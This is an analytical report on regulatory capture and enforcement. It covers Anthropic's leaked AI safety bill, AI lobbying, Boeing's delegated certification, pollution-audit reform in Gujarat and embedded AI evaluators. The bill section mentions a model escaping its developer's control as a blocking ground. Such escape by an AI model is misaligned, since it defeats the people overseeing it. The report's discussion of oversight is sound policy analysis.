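In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, drafted a federal AI safety law and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

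Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

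Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also have the court decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

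Losing a model could cost a developer far more than a fine, so the chance of a blocking order is part of its expected sanction. Lenient evaluators would lower the chance that anyone discovers a dangerous model, and the burden on the Commerce Department would lower the chance that a discovery leads to an order. The department could not correct either problem later, because the draft never authorizes it to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

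Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research. Both bills would override mostly the same state laws, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

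*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the government would keep its other national security powers. Because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, he argued, courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the power never gets used. He promised to revise the clauses on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

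Cimino compared the blocking procedure to the way the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the comparison because workplace-safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. He also argues that the harm from an AI model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. The argument is strong if the government uses the power well. Anthropic had reason to doubt that it would, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the company and its models had gone offline.

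Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded more in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published a post in which he admitted that the clauses on state law were too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and said it would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states.

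Whether the draft would have lowered expected sanctions depends on the baseline. Its provisions on evaluators and on blocking a model are weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Compared with existing law, it would add federal duties to test and report but take away some state powers. Congress has not adopted the draft, so it is not a case of capture. The House passed the swaps bill five months after the New York Times described Citigroup's role in it, but within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft. Swaps interested few voters, while an organized group of AI safety advocates was ready to read Anthropic's text clause by clause.

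### Lobbying totals and government pressure

US companies have to disclose each quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) give these totals for the first half of 2026:

| Company | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
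| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in these six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, and its first-quarter total was more than four times that of a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further spike in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta again spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It had spent about the same the quarter before, so the increase probably came from other companies.

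More than 100 companies also hired lobbyists for the first time as disputes over AI policy grew, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. If Kerr and colleagues are right about the cost of starting to lobby, many of these companies will keep lobbying after the current disputes end.

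Lobbying totals are a poor guide to influence over AI rules. They cover every issue on which a company lobbies, so Meta's include children's online safety and privacy, and Anthropic's include defense procurement and export controls. A company may also spend more because the government is treating it badly. Anthropic's spending grew while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over the military uses of its technology. Repeating a proposal doesn't ensure its success either. Around the start of December, Amodei again asked Congress to adopt his proposed rules, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

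The government's actions are better evidence that AI companies have not captured it completely. It imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Axios reports that it delayed the release of an OpenAI model. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is an early step, and many investigations end without a penalty. Strict treatment is also not always in the public interest. Hashim, who criticizes Anthropic's bill, calls the executive branch that targeted the company capricious.

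The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is decades older than either company, so neither helped write it. Dickinson argues for relying on general laws of this kind because laws against fraud and injury already cover most of what new technologies do, and statutes written for one technology give its largest companies a chance to shape them. But a ban on unfair practices is itself vague, and the commission has to show in each case what fairness required.

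## Firms that certify their own compliance

An agency can punish a violation only if someone finds it and tells the agency, and in many industries that person works for the firm. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a firm, or a body the firm pays, certify that the firm meets the rules. Regulators do this to save money and to use the knowledge of people who understand the product, so a firm can benefit from the arrangement without having captured the regulator.

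When a firm certifies its own compliance, the chance of detection, which is part of the expected sanction, depends on how often the certifier finds a fault and how often they report it. A firm's own engineers probably find more faults than a visiting inspector because they know the product better, but they have less reason to report them because the firm decides their pay and promotion. Suppose an outside inspector would find 40 percent of a firm's violations and report them all, while the firm's engineer would find 90 percent. If the engineer reports a third of these, the regulator learns of only 30 percent of all violations. The engineer is the better choice for the public only if they report more than about 44 percent of what they find.

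A certificate can also protect the firm if the regulator later discovers the violation. The firm can cite it as evidence that it thought it was complying, and the agency will have trouble proving that the violation was willful.

### What Boeing's engineers approved for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. At the end of production, the FAA or its delegate issues each aircraft an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

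The US government has used private people to examine aircraft since at least 1927. In 2005 the FAA merged several older arrangements into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, in which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. In the rule that created the program, the FAA (2005) argued that approvals by these organizations were as good as its own, and that delegating would free its staff for the most safety-critical work. Of the 36 people and organizations that commented, 14 opposed the rule, including United Airlines and two unions. Several wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead, and one warned that safety would decline over time if the FAA oversaw organizations and paid less attention to technical details. The FAA denied that it was introducing "any type of self-certification", on the grounds that a delegate is legally independent of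 the employer while acting for the agency.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how delegates became more dependent on their employer. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the ODA program, Boeing appoints and manages about 1,500 delegates, and Boeing managers stand between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

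Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an update of a plane first certified in 1967, under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk designs. But an international panel that reviewed the certification found that the agency first kept the safety documents for the plane's new flight-control software and later delegated them to Boeing.

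Boeing added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some conditions. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wings met the air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on Lion Air flight 610, and it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

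The House committee documented four cases in which Boeing's delegates did not pass on information that might have changed the FAA's decisions:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
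- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this violated no requirement and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard about the concern.
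- In 2017 a delegate knew that an alert meant to warn pilots of conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX planes. Boeing kept delivering them, and the delegate did not tell the FAA.

Boeing's staff had therefore found several of the most important problems. Another delegate had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing colleagues largely dismissed the question. The committee acknowledges that some of the delegates' silence broke no rule, because they had no general duty to report safety concerns. When delegates only have to check a design against a list of requirements, safety concerns can go unreported without the firm ordering anyone to hide them.

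Some delegates also felt pressure. In Boeing's own survey in November 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX program told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The FAA was poorly equipped to notice such problems. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 delegates. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the FAA let the company remove all mention of the software from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

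### Whether the FAA was captured

The committee blames the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote its report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, reached a narrower conclusion. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure its members' independence.

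The 2013 plan for describing MCAS is good evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny, but misleading a regulator is different from capturing it. FAA managers gave better evidence of capture when they overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey completed in 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

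The growth of delegation is harder to attribute to Boeing. The FAA was short of staff, and a 2012 law had required it to work with industry on improving certification. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. The FAA's defenders also pointed out that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But most planes flying then had designs older than the ODA program, so that record is weak evidence of how well the program checks new designs. Whatever caused its growth, delegation lowered the chance that the FAA would learn of a fault.

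### Who signs off each aircraft

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and, because of production problems, for 787s in 2022. Doing this earlier would not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design. The change was more relevant to the broken alert, which the approved design required to work.

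In 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in midair, and the FAA capped production of the model. The FAA says it had withdrawn Boeing's authority to clear its own jets to fly years before the accident, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) dates the withdrawal to the accident.

On September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternating weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without retaliation. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue all certificates for both models from July 20. Over eight months, it had found production quality comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued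 them.

Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA is a sensible way to compare them as certifiers, since the factory and the planes are the same. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that good results could win back its authority, so the trial may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterward. Now that the FAA has stopped alternating, it has lost the comparison that would reveal a decline. The FAA's argument about inspectors is stronger, because an inspector on the factory floor can see mistakes that are hidden in the finished plane.

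Critics object mainly to the delegates' position inside the company. In February 2017, before either MAX crash, three unions representing FAA staff and other workers argued that a profit-making company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly, and that audits after approval would probably miss unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping FAA engineers involved, but the MAX confirmed their warning. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* describes an expert panel that the agency appointed in 2023, under a law passed after the crashes, to review Boeing's safety management. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The objection holds even when inspection results are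 good, because a delegate's independence matters most when a serious fault would be expensive to report.

### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

The Boeing case cannot show how much difference independence would have made, because no 737 MAX was certified by independent engineers for comparison. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a comparison for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

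Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm visits the plant in each of three seasons and measures its emissions. Before the experiment, plants chose and paid their auditors. An audit firm could attract customers with a reputation for leniency, even though the board could strip dishonest auditors of their certification and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

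The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the board changed the system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
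- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulate matter, a mixture of dust and soot, but rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors put 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that held only 19 percent of the rechecked readings. Duflo and colleagues considered whether the auditors' readings clustered there because plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or because a captured regulator had set a limit that plants could barely meet. In either case, the rechecked readings would have clustered there too.

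The table combines all the pollutants, using figures calculated from the study's estimates. The last row divides the violations that auditors reported by those that the rechecks found.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to rechecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Approximate share of violations reported | 35% | 86% |

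If the engineer in the example at the start of this section reported 35 percent of the faults they found, the regulator would learn of fewer violations than it would from the outside inspector. If the engineer reported 86 percent, the regulator would learn of almost twice as many as from the inspector.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it had been assigned to, so better auditors do not explain the change. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research center with which the researchers are affiliated. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board punished large violations severely, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before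 the study. More honest reports might have changed little if the board had been unwilling to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone, for example, would not stop a plant from paying an auditor on the side. Some false reporting continued, and around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor.

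The method would be harder to apply to aircraft because few engineers outside Boeing know a 737 well enough to assess it, whereas Gujarat had dozens of qualified audit firms. But a regulator could still pay delegates from a central fund, to which manufacturers contribute, and recheck a random sample of their decisions.

### AI systems that their developers assess

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Before selling such a system, its provider needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. Article 43 of the Act determines who carries it out.

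| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems used in critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts or elections | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, including many medical devices | An outside body |

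A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider documents its reasons. The provider therefore has some control over whether the requirements apply, as well as over the finding that it has met them.

According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with these other uses of AI. The European Commission can extend outside assessment later. National authorities can inspect systems already on the market and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties. Self-assessment therefore makes detection less likely before a system goes on sale but leaves some chance of it afterwards. Nobody yet knows how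 large that chance is, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, may not help much. The Act requires these bodies to be independent of the companies they assess, but a provider generally chooses and pays its own. Gujarat's auditors were also separate companies, and they still produced false reports under the same financial arrangement.

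### Evaluators inside AI companies

The Act does not require this kind of certification for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, which it treats separately. Much of the outside checking of these models depends on agreements with their developers. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

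| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to employees' | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Can the company remove material from reports? | Yes, through narrow redactions | Yes, if it is confidential |
| Can it stop or delay publication? | It has no veto | It can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

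Before this agreement, METR's access was narrower. In the spring of 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI systems could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The reviewers could influence the text but had to rely on what Anthropic chose to show them. Staff working inside the company can find things that these reviewers would not have known to ask about.

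Their first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. That finding was inconvenient for Anthropic, and METR published it three weeks after the agreement became public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing its main reasons.

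#### What happened to resident bank examiners

The Federal Reserve has long stationed teams of examiners in the offices of the largest US banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the bank and submitted his "Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision" in 2009.

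Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked for problems less aggressively and did not follow up on them forcefully. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and deciding by consensus watered down their warnings. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions, even if they were disruptive. His evidence consists of interviews held after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, and he had no comparison group of non-resident examiners. But his interviewees had little reason to exaggerate their own organization's failings.

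Resident examiners at banks are in a stronger position than evaluators at AI companies in some ways. The law entitles examiners to a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away. Evaluators need the company's agreement to work there, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with it. METR has said that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Even an unpaid evaluator may be tempted to soften a finding to keep its access.

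AI evaluators can publish more freely than bank examiners, who must generally keep their findings confidential, so the public cannot tell when examiners have been too lenient. Examiners can, however, start a process that leads to fines or restrictions on a bank. METR cannot punish Anthropic, and its influence depends on what it can tell the public and the government, so redactions and delays weaken it more than they would a bank examiner. A company can take away much of an evaluator's power without vetoing a report, by removing its most important evidence or delaying it until after a model's release.

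OpenAI's four evaluators could check each other's work if their scopes overlap, somewhat as the engineering colleges checked auditors' work in Gujarat. Under the Gujarat reform, someone other than the plants also chose the auditors and paid them for accuracy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted those parts of the reform, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would not require them. A company could still hire a different evaluator the following year, and that same freedom let Gujarat's plants reward lenient auditors.

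## Whether political spending lowers penalties

Firms can also try to influence enforcement by spending openly on politics. In the United States, they hire lobbyists, and their managers give money to candidates. A company may not give its own money to federal candidates, so many set up a political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects donations from managers and passes them on. Firms have to disclose their lobbying and PAC spending, and agencies publish many of the penalties they impose, so researchers can match a firm's spending to its penalties.

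### Lighter treatment for those who spend

The broadest of these comparisons, Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2015), followed 11,115 US commercial and savings banks from 1999 to 2012. In a given year, federal supervisors took severe action against about 2 percent of them, such as issuing a cease-and-desist order, which is a court-enforceable ban on a risky practice. Supervisors base such decisions largely on confidential ratings of each bank's health, which Lambert approximated from published figures on capital, bad loans, earnings and similar items.

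Banks that lobbied were 0.8 percentage points less likely to face a severe enforcement action than other banks with similar finances, and those whose lobbyists had worked in government were 1.1 points less likely. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when supervisors acted far more often, both gaps were more than twice as large. The final version of *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, published in 2019, reports that banks that lobbied were 44.7 percent less likely to face a severe action.

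Only 360 banks lobbied at any time, so the estimate is based on a small group. It also depends on the measure used in place of the confidential ratings. If lobbying banks were healthier than their accounts suggested, even a fair supervisor would have acted against them less often. Bank size is less likely to explain the result, because it held when Lambert left out the largest tenth of banks.

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found a similar pattern at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where firms with long-term political ties were less likely to face an enforcement action and paid lower penalties when they did. Political spending had a larger effect when firms gave to politicians who could put pressure on the SEC, hired lobbyists who had worked there, or lobbied the agency directly. If this spending were only a sign of a large and respectable firm,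 how the money was spent should matter much less.

According to International Business Times, the study examined firms that corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006. Such corrections often prompt the SEC to investigate. Firms that raised their PAC contributions by $1 million over five years halved their probability of prosecution. But some corrections follow honest mistakes rather than fraud, and if that were more often true of politically connected firms, they would face fewer enforcement actions even without favorable treatment.

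Political money may protect managers as well as firms. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, studied 522 executives of 225 firms whom the SEC accused of fraud between 1999 and 2013. They added up what each executive and the firm's PAC gave to politicians while the fraud was going on. Comparing executives with similar roles and similar kinds of fraud, they found that each extra $10,000 a year went with:

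- a fine smaller by 1.88 percent of the executive's annual pay, or about $60,000;
- a ban on serving as a company officer or director that was 53 days shorter, worth up to $458,000 in pay;
- a 2.67 percent lower probability of a criminal investigation;
- 97 fewer days of probation and 89 fewer days in prison, for those whom the Justice Department prosecuted.

Cases against contributors also took longer to resolve, and slow SEC cases often end with a reduced penalty or none, especially when a new lawyer takes over. Executives who contributed received smaller penalties and were more likely to keep their jobs, but their firms received larger penalties. Shareholders already harmed by the fraud therefore bore part of the cost. Managers deciding whether to break a rule may care more about their own penalty than the firm's, so deterrence can weaken even if the total penalty stays the same.

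The study cannot show how many executives escaped charges. If contributions help executives do so, the most successful contributors are missing from the sample. The figures on fines are also less precise than they look, because the researchers found the actual pay of only 194 executives and used industry averages for another 217.

### Spending that follows trouble

Comparing firms that spend with firms that don't can mislead in either direction. Suppose 1,000 firms face a regulator who ignores politics. Half are well run and have a 1 percent chance of a penalty each year, and half are badly run and have a 5 percent chance. If 40 percent of the well-run firms lobby and only 10 percent of the badly run ones do, 1.8 percent of the lobbying firms will be penalized, compared with 3.4 percent of the rest. Lobbying then seems to cut the risk by 47 percent, though it has no effect.

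Now suppose that badly run firms lobby more because they expect trouble, and that 40 percent of them lobby, compared with 10 percent of well-run firms. If lobbying halves a firm's chance of a penalty, 2.1 percent of lobbying firms will be penalized, compared with 2.6 percent of the rest. Lobbying will then seem to cut the risk by only 19 percent.

Firms do increase their political spending when they are investigated. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* covers nearly two decades of SEC investigations, using records obtained partly through a freedom of information request. About half of the investigations involved firms that lobbied, more than double the share among firms in general. When an investigation began, politically active firms raised their lobbying spending by about 32 percent on average and shifted PAC contributions toward incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. This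 increase in spending would make lobbying look less effective than it is, so it cannot explain the lower penalties that Lambert and Correia found. It is also direct evidence that firms under investigation believe political spending helps them.

The remaining worry is that firms that spend on politics are better run, or have better lawyers, in ways the data do not show. Economists often deal with this by using an instrumental variable, something that changes how much firms spend but has no other connection with their penalties. Lambert used the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington, reasoning that lobbying costs more from farther away.

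To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 6 percent of banks near Washington lobby and 2 percent of distant ones do. Supervisors act against 1.96 percent of the near banks and 2 percent of the distant ones. If distance affects enforcement only through lobbying, the extra 4 points of lobbying caused the 0.04-point difference in enforcement, so lobbying lowers a bank's chance of an action by 0.04 / 0.04 = 1 percentage point. Management quality does not bias this estimate as long as it does not vary with distance.

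That condition is hard to verify, and small violations can greatly distort the estimate. In the example, the calculation multiplies any difference between near and distant banks by 25, so if near banks were slightly healthier, lobbying would appear to have a large effect. Lambert's other instrument, the number of offices a bank had in 1998, predicts lobbying because larger organizations lobby more, but supervisors may also treat larger banks differently. With both instruments, one method gave an effect of 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.8, and another gave a much larger one. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size seems uncertain.

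### Close elections and rival firms

Close elections provide a better source of chance variation in companies' political connections. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, studied companies whose PACs had backed congressional candidates between 1980 and 2010 in races decided by less than five percentage points. Luck largely determines who wins such races, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble those that backed narrow losers.

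The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated companies that had backed more winning candidates and those that had backed fewer equally often under the Clean Air Act, and the two groups' regulated emissions did not differ. Companies with more winners nevertheless received fewer penalties and smaller fines. The effect was stronger when the politicians had more power over the agency, for instance by sitting on committees that oversee it. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's share of winners lowered its total penalties by about 4.4 percent. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates had all won would pay about 13 percent less than one whose candidates had all lost.

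The result for total fines is barely statistically significant, and the percentages are rough because most companies pay no fine in most years. The study also measures only the effect of having a few more allies in Congress. Companies on both sides of the comparison had usually supported politicians in safe seats too, so a company's whole political network could lower penalties by more than 13 percent.

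*Persuasion in the Political Marketplace* (Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle, 2026) uses data from 2001 to 2013 on more than 8,400 facilities that handle toxic chemicals. About 2 percent of them received a fine of $10,000 or more in a given year. A company's own lobbying of the EPA made no difference to its chance of a fine, but its competitors' lobbying did. At facilities with highly toxic chemicals, the chance rose from 3 to 3.8 percent when competitors lobbied heavily instead of lightly. At less toxic facilities, it fell from 2.3 to 0.8 percent.

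Barber and colleagues attribute this pattern to companies informing on their rivals. Companies that lobby build relationships with officials, which they can use to report a rival's violations. A senior EPA official told them that some companies report rivals because they resent paying for compliance while competitors undercut them. The pattern was about twice as strong where a lobbying competitor had a facility within 50 kilometers, which made it easier to learn what its neighbor was doing. The researchers describe their results as associations, not proof of cause. They also had to guess how much of each company's lobbying went to the EPA, because companies disclose only a total and a list of the agencies they contacted.

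The two studies are compatible if a company gains more from allies in Congress, which controls the EPA's budget, than from talking to the EPA. The banks in Lambert's study also lobbied Congress in the vast majority of cases. But informing limits what any of these companies can buy, because a violation that saves a firm money usually hurts a competitor, who then has a reason to report it to the agency.

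### Favors or information

Lighter penalties do not prove capture if lobbying gives the regulator accurate information. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel modeled how an honest agency could reward such disclosure and tested the idea on 173 large US bank holding companies, which own banks. They used the quality of a company's governance as a sign of how well it manages risk, which supervisors cannot observe directly. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against the banks of well-governed companies and more against the banks of poorly governed ones. Well-governed companies that lobbied also performed better afterward.

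If supervisors sold leniency to any bank willing to pay, this pattern would not appear, because poorly governed banks would have the most reason to buy it. Supervisors may still be doing favors, however. They may find it safer to indulge a well-governed bank, which is less likely to fail and embarrass them. Poorly governed companies may also lobby because they already expect an enforcement action.

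Lambert's evidence on risk weighs against the idea that lobbying passed on good news, because the banks that lobbied were less sound than others. On a standard measure of how far a bank is from failure, they were worse by 5 percent of the average, and they also performed worse. Lambert suggests that banks expecting leniency take more risks. One of the two samples has only large groups and the other has almost every bank in the country, so information may matter more for large groups and favors more for the rest.

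Cartels, in which competitors illegally agree on prices or divide up customers, allow a closer comparison because their members commit the same offense together. Girard, Gnabo and Londoño van Rutten found in *Lobbying And Cartel Enforcement* that, within a cartel, firms that spent more on lobbying received smaller sanctions. The link was stronger when the head of the antitrust authority was politically aligned with the president, which suggests that lobbying wins favors. It was also stronger for firms that qualified for the leniency program by confessing and cooperating, which suggests that lobbying works through the exchange of information. The researchers think both explanations play a part, but that information matters more.

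#### More questions from the SEC

The most direct challenge to the idea of a captured SEC comes from an earlier stage of oversight, the review of company filings. SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and if they have questions, they send a comment letter that the company must answer. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied these letters from 2005 to 2012. Companies that made political contributions had a 38.5 percent chance of receiving one in a year, compared with 33.7 percent for otherwise similar companies that did not. Reviews of the contributing companies also covered more topics, took more rounds of correspondence and more often involved a supervisor. The finding held in instrumental-variable tests that used the political spending of similar companies in the same industry and voter turnout in the company's state.

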